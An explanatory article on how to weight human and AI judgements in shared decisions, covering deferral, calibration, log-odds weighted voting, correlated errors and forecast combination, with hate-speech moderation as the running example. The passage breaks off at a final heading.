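# How to weight human and AI judgements in shared decisions

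## What does it mean to weight a human's judgement against an AI's?

Human-AI decision making is the study of decisions in which a person and an AI model each give an opinion on the same case. For example, doctors read scans alongside image classifiers, fact-checkers work with language models, and social media companies use both moderators and automated detectors to check posts. An opinion's weight is the number that determines how much it counts when the two opinions differ.

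Suppose a post on a social network swears at length about a politician. A hate-speech detector gives a 90% chance that the post is hateful. A moderator finds it crude but not hateful, since it attacks no protected group, and would put the chance at 30% if asked for a number. Detectors get this kind of post wrong quite often. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a study of tweets in several languages, an average of 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of hate scores were offensive but not hateful. So the moderator may well be right. But she also makes mistakes, and the platform needs a rule for cases where she and the detector disagree. Both are judges, which here means any person or AI model that gives an opinion on a case.

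### Merging, deferral and advice

Merging means computing one decision from the opinions of all judges. In the version that Jie (2025), in *Learning to Collaborate*, uses, each judge scores every option, a weight multiplies each judge's scores, and the option with the highest total wins. For a single post and two judges this comes to

combined score = (human weight × 0.30) + (AI weight × 0.90)

Suppose the platform removes any post that scores above 0.5. With weights of 0.6 for the moderator and 0.4 for the detector, the score is 0.54 and the post is removed. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.48 and the post stays up. The outcome changes only because of the weights, since both judges' opinions stay the same. The weights can also differ between cases. Jie computes them for each case from learned profiles of the judges, called "capability vectors".

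If both judges give only a yes-or-no answer on whether to remove a post, a simple weighted majority always follows the judge with the larger weight, and the other judge's answer never changes the result. The designer can still choose how much agreement a removal requires. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes two such rules: act only if both judges say yes, or act if either does. According to the paper, the stricter rule may help when the thing sought is rare, because it reduces false alarms, and the looser rule may help when it is common. Under either rule, the weights matter only when the judges disagree, so they don't affect a post that both call hateful.

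In deferral, a system passes a case to one judge, usually from the AI to a human. The platform might let the detector decide alone on posts that score above 0.9 or below 0.1 and send everything in between to the moderator. Whoever decides a given post has a weight of one, and the other has a weight of zero. Campagner and colleagues sharply distinguish deferral from the integration of two judgements, because under deferral only one agent produces the final answer. Deferral is attractive in practice because the moderator reads only a fraction of the posts, and researchers can measure that fraction. *Careful Judge* (2026) reports how often the system defers to a human for each of eight hate-speech detectors, whose own error rates run from 14.5% to 44.7%.

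The all-or-nothing weight holds only while the moderator decides without any information from the detector. If her screen also shows the detector's score, it may influence her judgement, and so it serves as advice. Even knowing that the system passed the case on might affect her. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) pointed out that the earlier work it reviewed did not model how deferral, or telling people about it, affects their accuracy.

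When the AI only advises, the usual sequence, as *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) describes it, is that the person forms a judgement, sees the AI's recommendation, and then makes a final decision, which the recommendation may have "nudged". The person still gives the AI's answer some weight, though she may not be able to say how much. An observer can calculate the weight from her answers before and after she sees the AI's. If the moderator starts at 30%, sees the detector's 90% and settles on 45%, she has moved 15 of the 60 points between them, so she gave the detector's answer a weight of 0.25. On the next post she might give it 0.8. Most experiments have used this arrangement, in which nobody sets the weight. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that in over 95% of the systems a human made the final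 decision after input from an AI.

The idea that people assign a weight to each judgement in their heads is a simplification. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, distinguish picking one of the two answers from an exchange that can end in a different answer. The exchange may end in an average of two numerical estimates. A doctor and a diagnostic model that start with different diagnoses may, after some back and forth, reach a third that no weighting of the first two would have produced.

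A person who adopts the AI's answer in place of their own shows deference. This is different from deferral, in which a system defers a case. Deference is fine when the AI is right. Following the AI's answer when it is wrong is over-reliance, as when the moderator takes down the merely crude post because of the 90%. Rejecting the AI's answer when it is right is under-reliance, as when the post contains a coded slur that the moderator doesn't know and she leaves it up. Usage varies. Campagner and colleagues, for instance, speak of "beneficial over-reliance" when a person who was wrong adopts an AI answer that was right.

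### When is a judge wrong, and when is a combination better?

The merging formula used the detector's 90% without adjustment, which is safe only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the posts it scores at 90%, about 90 in every 100 should turn out to be hateful. If only 70 do, the detector is overconfident. Replacing 0.90 with 0.70 in the formula, with the weights still at 0.6 and 0.4, lowers the result from 0.54 to 0.46, so the post stays up. People can be badly calibrated too, and a moderator's "30%" is probably a rougher estimate than a detector's score.

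Error correlation is the extent to which two judges tend to be wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. Suppose the moderator and the detector are each wrong on 10 posts out of 100. If they are wrong on the same 10 posts, they agree on every wrong answer, and no choice of weights can correct them. If their mistakes do not overlap, they disagree on 20 posts, and one of them is right about each.

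All of this assumes a ground truth, the answer researchers treat as correct when they score accuracy. For hate speech, that answer comes from other people. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of its authors labelled every post independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) observe in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that the best labels come from expert consensus or extensive quality control. Because this is expensive, researchers commonly use the pooled answers of several annotators instead. So when a study counts the moderator's decision as an error, it often means that she disagreed with a small group of her peers.

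When the correct answers are known, we can test whether combining human and AI judgements helped, but the result depends heavily on what we compare the combination with. Augmentation means that the combination is more accurate than the human alone, while synergy means that it is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment by Cabrera and co-workers, who gave people the same kind of AI help on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The 14-point gain for people was augmentation, but a website that cared only about accuracy would have done better to use the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%, which is synergy.

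Many papers call synergy "complementarity", and *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) called it "complementary team performance". It is the harder standard, and combinations on average fail to meet it, according to Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. Ferrario and colleagues stress that nobody can check for it when the decision is made, because the check needs the ground truth, and that a poor human and a poor AI can achieve it merely by being less bad together than either is alone.

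### What "human level" means

The common claim that an AI has reached "human level" at some task is nearly useless for setting weights unless people specify the task, the set of cases and the group of humans the AI was compared with.

Measured accuracy can depend heavily on which cases are used. In the Bluesky study, the human labellers judged 2.7% of randomly drawn posts unsafe, compared with 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky's moderation had already acted on. A program that called every post safe would detect no unsafe posts, yet it would be right 97.3% of the time on the random posts and 16.3% of the time on the others.

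The choice of humans to compare an AI with matters as much. Research on Atari video games long used a scale where random play scores 0% and a human baseline scores 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the human world records on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400%. The game-playing program Rainbow, with a median of about 200%, therefore counted as superhuman by the usual standard but scored far below the best humans. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) raised a similar problem with language tests and recommended that researchers train and pay the human participants properly before claiming that a machine had beaten them.

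More recent proposals try to fix the comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that people do the same tasks as the AI under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools, and suggests a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample seems sensible for a general test of cognition, but it is the wrong group for a platform whose alternative to the detector is a trained moderator. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, prefer to report where a model falls in the whole distribution of human performance, which shows when a model does better than typical people but worse than the best. Some experiments on combined systems replace people with a synthetic expert, a simulated human whose errors follow a rule set by the researchers. For example, the expert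 might always be right about English posts and guess on the rest. Synthetic experts are useful for testing a method, but outperforming one is not evidence of how a system compares with real moderators.

There is no single human level for a model to match, because agreement between annotators varies with the material. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok with German-speaking annotators, found that pairs of annotators agreed on 56–69% of items in contested topics and on over 90% in clear-cut ones. An independent expert matched the majority label on 88.3% of a sample of 120 items. A model with the same score would be level with the expert on that measure, but a reader who treated the labels as fact would count it as wrong 12% of the time. *AltRA-Test* (2026) notes more generally that individual annotators also depart from the majority, so no human would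 get a perfect score either. Help is most needed with contested posts, but *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, reports that disputed content is harder for models too.

Calderon and colleagues account for this variety in their test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. They leave out one annotator at a time and compare how well the model and that annotator each agree with the rest. They then use a statistical test to decide whether the model outperforms that annotator, with an allowance in the model's favour because human labour costs more. The model passes if it outperforms at least half of the annotators by this standard, so it can pass even when the best annotator is better than it. They also propose a variant that compares a model with a single expert, which is more relevant to anyone who has that annotator on staff.

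A model can also be more accurate than a person overall but worse on one kind of case. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful. The moderator catches 80 of them and correctly clears 810 of the 900 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 89%. The detector catches only 60 but clears 873, for an accuracy of 93.3%. The detector is more accurate overall, but it misses twice as many hateful posts. It has what Campagner and colleagues call an "algorithmic advantage", which is a lead in overall accuracy. It does not meet the stronger assumption they call "Meehl's postulate", after the psychologist Paul Meehl, which is that the algorithm is better both at detecting the thing and at ruling it out.

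Something like this may be happening at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The company says its newer moderation systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans, while employees say the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both statements could be true, but it is hard to tell because the 13% comes from internal tests. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the accounts it consulted do not explain what counted as an error or which languages the tests covered, and that no one has independently verified the figure.

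### Why near-equal accuracy changes the question

Older designs mostly fixed the roles in advance, with the human as the authority and the AI as a tool. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) sorts the field into human oversight of models, models that abstain or defer, and human input into training. The person is a supervisor in the first, a fallback in the second and a teacher in the third. But *Human-AI Symbiosis* (2021) allowed for a human and an AI complementing each other as peers, as well as for one helping the other.

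Fixed roles are reasonable when one judge is much better. Suppose the moderator is right on 95 posts out of 100 and the detector on 60. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The moderator is wrong on only 5 posts, so the detector can be right against her at most 5 times. She is right on 35 more posts overall, so she must also be right in 35 more disputes than the detector. Even in the worst case for her, she is right in 40 of 45 disputes, so a platform that always sides with her will seldom make the wrong choice.

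Now suppose the human and the AI are each right on 90 posts out of 100. Each is then right in exactly half of their disagreements, however many there are, so overall accuracy gives no reason to believe one over the other. Any such reason has to come from something else, such as how confident each judge is or what kind of post it is.

A small lead in average accuracy is not enough on its own to justify always following the AI, because the sensible weights also depend on how often the AI and the humans make the same mistakes. Take Meta's 13% and assume, purely for illustration, that human reviewers err on 100 posts in 1,000 and the AI on 87. If they never err on the same post, they disagree on 187 posts, and the AI is right on 100 of them and the humans on 87. Always following the AI would then overrule 87 correct human decisions. If instead every AI mistake is also a human mistake, they disagree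 on only 13 posts and the AI is right on all of them, so the reviewers add nothing to accuracy. Meta is already choosing how much to rely on AI. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that language models have taken over roughly half of the company's human moderation requests and that Meta plans to pass 90% for some types of content.

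*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that where the AI is more accurate, a person can improve simply by always following its advice. Ethical and legal considerations aside, it is then unclear why the person should be involved. Jie responds by putting humans and AI models on one scale, as decision makers with different strengths. Jie argues that the gap between human and AI capabilities is narrowing and that for some tasks it is already smaller than the gap between one human and another. This is plausible for hate speech, given how often annotators disagree about contested posts.

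Comparing a human and an AI on a common scale of accuracy still leaves out who is accountable for the decision. Ferrario and colleagues note that in the standard advice setting, the human remains accountable for the outcome. A platform may want a person in that position even if the person is no more accurate than the model. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its experts remain in charge of writing its policies and evaluating the AI systems. According to Infobae, the same document leaves the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts to humans.

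## What weights are best when the two err independently?

In the simplest version of the problem, the moderator and the detector each say only whether a post is hateful, and the platform knows how often each is right, say 80% of the time for the moderator and 90% for the detector. An exact formula gives the weight each vote should get if three conditions hold. Half of the posts must be hateful, so that both answers are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes ("equal priors"). Each judge must be as accurate on hateful posts as on harmless ones. The two must also err independently, so that the moderator is no more or less likely to be wrong about a post when the detector is wrong about it. Independence is a strong assumption for two judges who read the same post, since the same thing may mislead both.

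### The log-odds rule

Suppose the detector calls a post hateful and the moderator calls it harmless. If the post is hateful, the detector is right and the moderator is wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the post is harmless, the detector is wrong and the moderator is right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Hateful and harmless posts are equally common, so the odds that this one is hateful are 18 to 8, or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 69%.

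There is a quicker route to the same number. A judge with accuracy p has odds of p/(1 − p) of being right, which come to 9 for the detector and 4 for the moderator. When two judges agree we multiply their odds, and when they disagree we divide one by the other, which here gives 9/4 = 2.25. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, explain that the logarithm is a convenient trick for turning this multiplication into a sum. Each vote gets the weight

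weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the side with the larger total wins. The detector's weight is ln 9 = 2.20 and the moderator's is ln 4 = 1.39. The larger total always belongs to the more probable answer. Since the rule picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes, no other way of using the same votes can be right more often.

| Accuracy | Odds of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
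| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

A judge who does no better than a coin flip gets no weight. Weight rises steeply as accuracy nears 100%, so improving from 90% to 99% adds more weight than improving from 50% to 90%.

The economists Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, published the rule for group decisions. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, stated the same theorem, which Shapley had proved independently. They left out his proof because it resembled ones already in print, and acknowledged that the mathematics was already known in pattern recognition. In machine learning the same rule goes by the name of naive Bayes, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in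 *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out. (Anyone who checks the 1984 paper will find a weight of 0.95 for a 90% judge. The printed figures are base-10 logarithms, although the text says base e. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the results are the same.)

Shapley and Grofman found it counterintuitive that a judge's weight under this rule depends only on that judge's own accuracy, and not on who else is voting or how many they are. A platform that replaces its detector can therefore keep the moderator's weight the same. Her influence may still change, because whether her weight of 1.39 is enough to change an outcome depends on the other judges' weights.

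### Why two bare votes only pick the better judge

Out of 100 posts, the detector and the moderator are both right on 72 and both wrong on 2. Only the detector is right on 18, and only the moderator is right on 8. The detector is therefore right on 69% of the 26 posts where they disagree. Because it has the larger weight, the pair's decision follows it on all 26. The pair is right on 72 + 18 = 90 posts, the same number the detector would have got right without her.

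The moderator's 8 correct objections are lost because nothing in a bare vote distinguishes them from her 18 mistaken ones. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the judge with the larger weight always decides, and if that becomes the moderator, the pair's accuracy drops to 80%. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies the log-odds rule to panels of language models and proves that the combination is sure to beat a given judge if that judge's weight is less than the sum of all the others'. A pair never meets this condition for its better judge, whose weight is never less than the other's. With K answer options, the paper's weight becomes ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). Having more than two options therefore raises both judges' weights, but the better one still wins every dispute.

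The result also applies to advice. *Casting votes of antecedents play a key role in successful sequential decision-making* (Ito and Sasaki, 2023) studies people who answer one after another and can see the earlier answers. The second person should always copy the first person's answer if the first is more accurate, and always ignore it if the first is less accurate. So a moderator who sees only the yes or no of a more accurate detector, and cares only about accuracy, should always follow it.

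The platform can still use her vote to identify which decisions are less reliable. When she and the detector agree, their answer is right 97% of the time. When they disagree, the detector's answer is right only 69% of the time, but the platform has no better answer to use.

The conclusion can fail when the priors are unequal. Suppose that only 10% of the posts are hateful. Each post then starts with log-odds of ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 of being hateful, and a yes from the detector only brings the total to zero. The total is positive only when both judges say yes, so the best rule is to remove a post only if both call it hateful. Shapley and Grofman call this kind of requirement a special majority. The rule is right on 95.4% of posts, against 90% for the detector alone, so two bare votes do produce synergy in this case. All of the gain comes from fewer wrongful removals. The rule catches only 72%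 of the hateful posts, against 90% for the detector, so a platform that minds missed hate speech more than wrongful removals may prefer the detector alone. Berend and Kontorovich consider unequal priors a minor complication, since the base rate is easy to estimate from data, and regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption.

If half of the posts are again hateful, the pair needs either a confidence rating for each case or another judge, in addition to its two votes.

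### Confidence on the individual case

Suppose the detector also reports how confident it is about each post, and its confidence is calibrated. It calls one post hateful with 60% confidence. The formula stays the same, but p is now the chance that this particular answer is right, so the detector's weight is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The moderator's weight is still 1.39, so if she calls the post harmless, her answer wins, and the probability that it is right is 73% (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 against 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12). She now overrules the detector whenever its confidence is below 80%. If she reports her confidence on each post too, the rule follows whichever of the two is more confident, as Meyen and colleagues note.

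Suppose the detector is 60% confident on a fifth of the posts and 97.5% confident on the rest, for an average of 90%. The rule follows the moderator on the uncertain fifth, where she is right 80% of the time, and the detector everywhere else. Overall accuracy rises to 94%, even though she is the weaker judge. This gain depends on her staying 80% accurate on the posts where the detector is uncertain, and it disappears if her accuracy there falls to 60%. The study of Reddit moderators mentioned earlier found that disputed content is harder for models too, which suggests that some drop in her accuracy is likely.

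Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, worked out how much confidence can improve combined accuracy when judges are independent and calibrated. For a detector that is right 90% of the time and a moderator who is right 80% of the time, their formulas give a combined accuracy of between 90% and 96%. It is 90% if neither judge's confidence ever varies, and 96% if each judge either knows the answer for certain or is guessing. In the second case, the detector would know the answer on 80% of posts and the moderator on 60%. Both would be guessing on 8% of posts (0.2 × 0.4), and they would get half of those wrong.

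*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) provides some experimental support for this. Neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models tried to tell the real abstract of a neuroscience paper from a copy with altered results. The models were more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert still improved every team of models, as long as the method used each member's confidence. When the researchers set all the confidences to the same value, adding an expert no longer reliably helped. In a second task, where people and image classifiers labelled noisy pictures, removing confidence did no harm, so the benefit of adding a person there must have come from something else. The researchers left out the models that did best on the neuroscience test because a vastly superior model may leave a human nothing to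 add. Llama 2 is now several generations old, and an expert might well add less to a current model.

### A third judge

Now go back to bare votes and add a second moderator, who is also right 80% of the time and errs independently of the other two judges. Together the moderators weigh 2.77, more than the detector's 2.20, so they overrule it when they agree with each other. When they disagree, the detector decides. This is ordinary majority voting, and it is right on 92.8% of posts:

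- all three judges are right on 57.6%;
- the detector and exactly one moderator are right on 28.8%;
- both moderators are right, against the detector, on 6.4%.

Adding another moderator gains 2.8 points, and she needs to look only at the 26% of posts on which the first two judges disagree.

Adding the two moderators helps only if they are accurate enough. By the condition that Ai and colleagues prove, their weights must add up to more than 2.20, so if they are equally accurate, each must be right more than 75% of the time. Two moderators at 70% have a combined weight of only 1.69. The detector should then decide alone, because a majority vote would lower accuracy from 90% to 86.8%. The best rule can change abruptly as members improve. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, a group has accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, and the best member should decide everything. If the weakest member improves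 to 65%, the group should switch to majority voting.

The third judge could also be a second AI model, but its errors are less likely to be independent of the first model's. Yáñez and colleagues found that the language models were more like one another than like the experts in which test items were difficult for them.

Confidence is useful in a panel of three as well. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues describe three students judging whether a suspect is guilty. One says innocent and is 76% confident, and the other two say guilty but are only 51% confident. A majority vote would convict, but the log-odds rule gives a verdict of innocent with a combined confidence of 75%, because two near-guesses barely count against one fairly confident answer. According to Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time can together be right between 78.4% and 89.2% of the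 time, depending on how well each can tell sure answers from unsure ones.

### Exact parity

If the detector and the moderator are both right 90% of the time, their weights are equal and every disagreement is a tie. Whichever one the platform follows when they disagree, its decisions will be right 90% of the time, so it can choose on other grounds, such as cost or who should be accountable.

Extra information helps more when the two judges are equally accurate than when one is better. If they are equal, any difference in confidence can settle a disagreement, and so can any third judge who is better than chance. Adding someone who is right only 60% of the time would raise the accuracy of two 90% judges from 90% to 91.8%. With the 90/80 pair, a third judge has to be right more than 69% of the time to change any decision. In a larger example from Shapley and Grofman, two members are right 90%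 of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong member alone, but the group reaches 92.7% if the two strong members decide whenever they agree and the three weak ones break their ties.

### Errors in the estimated accuracies

A platform never knows p exactly and has to estimate it from past cases. With two bare votes, the decision depends only on which estimate is higher. If the platform underestimates its 90% detector at 83%, its decisions stay the same, because 83% is still above the moderator's 80%. If it estimates the detector at 79%, it sides with the moderator in every dispute and accuracy falls to 80%. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in groups of any size, accuracy falls in steps as one estimate moves away from the truth, dropping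 only where the decision rule changes.

The closer the two weights are, the more easily a small error in them can give the less accurate judge the final say. If the true accuracies are 86% and 84%, a platform needs roughly 2,500 labelled posts before the gap is twice its standard error. Bai and colleagues warn that a tiny error can cause a drop when the true value lies right at the edge of a step. In such cases the error can change decisions, but it lowers accuracy only slightly because the competing answers are almost equally likely to be right. For example, choosing the 84% judge over the 86% judge changes the outcome of every disagreement but lowers accuracy by two percentage points.

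The same researchers' numerical examples suggest that overestimating a judge tends to do more harm than underestimating one. In the panel of one detector and two moderators, any estimate of the detector's accuracy from just above 50% up to 94% leads to the same majority vote. At an estimate of 95%, the detector's weight is 2.94, more than the moderators' combined 2.77, so it decides every case alone and accuracy drops from 92.8% to 90%. But in the original pair, underestimating the detector does harm and overestimating it doesn't.

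Small samples can produce the most extreme overestimates. A judge who got all ten test posts right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and so an infinite weight, which no number of colleagues could outvote. For a judge who was right on k of m test cases, Berend and Kontorovich derive a safer weight, which is ln((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)) if every level of accuracy was equally likely beforehand. For ten out of ten this gives 2.40, the weight of someone who is right about 92% of the time.

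## What if humans and AI make the same mistakes?

The log-odds rule treats the moderator's mistakes and the detector's as unrelated, but sarcasm or unfamiliar slang could mislead both. If their accuracies stay at 80% and 90% but their errors have a correlation of 0.4, where 0 means unrelated, both are wrong on about 7 out of 100 posts instead of 2. The detector alone is right on about 13 instead of 18, and the moderator alone is right on about 3 instead of 8.

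This makes their agreement less reliable, since a shared answer is right 92% of the time instead of 97%. It also strengthens the case for siding with the detector, which is now right in 80% of disagreements instead of 69%. Even someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be only 3 percentage points more accurate than the detector alone. At a correlation of 0.67, the highest possible given their accuracies, the moderator makes every mistake the detector makes, so she cannot correct any of them.

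### The best weight for two estimates

The effect of correlation on weights is easiest to calculate when the judges give numbers. Suppose a manager and a forecasting model each estimate how many appeals the platform will receive next week. The combined estimate gives the manager a weight of w and the model a weight of 1 − w. Let h and a be the error spreads of the human and the AI (the standard deviations of their errors), and let r be the correlation between those errors. If neither judge guesses too high or too low on average, the variance of the combined error is

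variance = w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·a·h

The last term comes from the error that the two share. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the human weight with the smallest variance:

w = (a² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2·r·a·h)

Suppose the model's error spread is 100 appeals. The table shows the best weight for a manager whose spread is 200 and for one whose spread is the same as the model's.

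| Error correlation | Weight of the 200 manager | Combined spread | Weight of the 100 manager | Combined spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 89 | 50% | 71 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 97 | 50% | 79 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100 | 50% | 87 |
| 0.8 | −33% | 89 | 50% | 95 |

The weaker judge's weight reaches zero when r equals the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger, here 100/200, and turns negative above that. If the model estimates 1,000 and the manager 1,300, the best estimate at r = 0.8 is 900. The two tend to err in the same direction and the manager errs further, so a higher estimate from the manager suggests that the model's is also too high. Using a negative weight is risky in practice. If the true correlation were 0, a weight of −33% would raise the spread from 100, for the model alone, to 149. A designer who isn't sure of r would do better to leave the manager's estimate out.

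When the human and the AI are equally accurate, each should get half the weight whatever the correlation (r) between their errors, although combining them helps less as the correlation rises. When they are only nearly equal, the best weight can depend heavily on the correlation. If the AI's errors have a spread of 100 and a manager's have a spread of 110, the manager should get 45% of the weight at r = 0, 27% at r = 0.8 and only 4% at r = 0.9. Even at r = 0.9, though, equal weights do little harm, giving a spread of 102 instead of 100.

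The formula comes from economic forecasting, where Bates and Granger (1969) introduced it in *The Combination of Forecasts*. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits them and D. J. Reid with the first general model for combining forecasts optimally. One of Bates and Granger's examples, which *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces, used two statistical methods to predict the passenger miles flown by airlines in 1953. The mean squared errors were 196 and 188 for the methods alone and 150 for their simple average. These figures imply that the methods' errors had a correlation of about 0.56. If the errors had been uncorrelated, the average would have had a mean squared error of 96.

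The best possible weights would have barely improved on 150 in that example, because the two methods were almost equally good. The economist Graham Elliott writes that Bates and Granger noticed that simple averages are hard to beat with weights estimated from data, and that forecasters have puzzled over this ever since.

### How large a gap can a pair bridge?

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) did a similar analysis for classification. They created the ImageNet-16H dataset by distorting each of 1,200 photographs with four levels of noise. The photographs covered 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. Each of 145 people classified 200 images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers, from AlexNet to DenseNet, labelled the same images after varying amounts of training on noisy pictures. All five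 are old designs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how current models compare with people.

The researchers' model gives each judge an internal score for every category, with the true category scoring higher on average. The scores follow a normal distribution, and two judges' scores can be correlated. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. So a person and a classifier together provided more independent information about an image than two people or two classifiers did.

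Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" in an unusual sense, to mean that a human-AI pair beats both a pair of humans and a pair of AIs. They found that mixed pairs did this only when the difference between human and AI accuracy fell within a relatively narrow band. Their formula shows how the width of that band depends on correlation. For their predictions, they used correlations of 0.33 between human and AI and 0.71 between two AIs. With those values and a classifier that is right on 90% of images, by my reading of the formula, a human must be right on roughly 70% of images for the mixed pair to beat two such classifiers. If human and AI scores were uncorrelated, less than 40% would be enough.

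Synergy in the sense used here is easier to reach. Under the same formula, a mixed pair beats the better single judge at almost any gap in ability, as long as whoever combines the answers knows both judges' abilities and the correlation exactly. The exception is the gap at which the variance formula also gives the weaker judge zero weight.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim a stricter limit in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* They argue that no rule based on the judges' answers and confidence can produce synergy once the correlation between the judges' errors exceeds a threshold. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions and assumes normally distributed evidence with equal variance. The formula for the threshold also assumes accuracy near 50%. For two equally accurate judges, it gives a threshold roughly equal to their accuracy.

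The exact threshold is doubtful. For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The published proof is only a sketch, and for equally accurate judges it seems to lead to a different result. Such a pair achieves synergy if, when they disagree, the more confident judge is right more than half the time. In the model of Steyvers and colleagues, this is possible at any correlation below 1. The paper's data are more persuasive. Among 4,000 human-AI pairs from ImageNet-16H, those below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average, while those above it gained 0.3, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

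### Why the weights must vary between cases

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, leave correlation aside and divide cases into types. Within each type, the human and the AI each have a fixed loss, which is how far off they are on average. The paper assumes that the combined loss for a type depends only on those two losses and lies between them. It treats the combined loss's position between the two as the human's weight.

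In their example, doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and the two types of patient are equally common.

| | Doctor's loss | AI's loss | Doctor's weight | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The combination beats the AI even though the doctor is much worse on average, because her judgement gets a high weight for the type of patient she judges better than the AI does. If she trusted herself on the wrong type of patient, so that the two weights were swapped, the average loss would be 0.80, which is worse than either judge alone.

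Under these assumptions, Donahue and colleagues prove that synergy is impossible if both judges' losses are the same for every type, if one judge is at least as good as the other on every type, or if the human's weight never changes. They also give an exact condition. When the AI is better on average, synergy requires that

(human's average loss − AI's average loss) × average human weight < covariance of the human's weight with the human's relative advantage

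In the example, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.175. The difference, 0.05, is the gain over the AI. When the human and the AI perform equally well overall, the left side is zero, so any tendency to give the human more weight where she is relatively better produces synergy.

The result on fixed weights assumes that the combined loss stays between the two individual losses. This rules out errors cancelling within a type of case. If the manager guesses 900 appeals, the model guesses 1,100 and the true number is 1,000, for example, the errors cancel and the average is better than both guesses. The variance formula allows this, so two equal judges can gain from a constant 50/50 split under that formula without contradicting the result on fixed weights.

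Errors also cannot cancel in a yes-or-no dispute, where one judge already has the right answer. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) formalizes this using a much stricter benchmark, an imaginary chooser who picks the better judge on every case. Combined numerical estimates can beat that chooser. But in yes-or-no classification, a rule whose output always lies between the two judges' probabilities cannot beat it under standard ways of scoring probabilities.

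Humans and AI can still achieve synergy when some types of case, such as blurry scans, are harder for both. Donahue and colleagues give a second example in which the doctor and the AI both do worse on type 1, and the combined loss is still 0.45. Synergy depends on how much their relative strengths differ between types. But whenever a system achieves synergy in this framework, at least one type of case does no better than it would with the human alone. In the table, the loss for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46, which would be a serious problem if they all belonged to one ethnic group.

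People who judge some cases better than the AI may also stop using that advantage. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which an AI's strong lead over people makes them less likely to correct its errors.

### Why no rule is safe in advance

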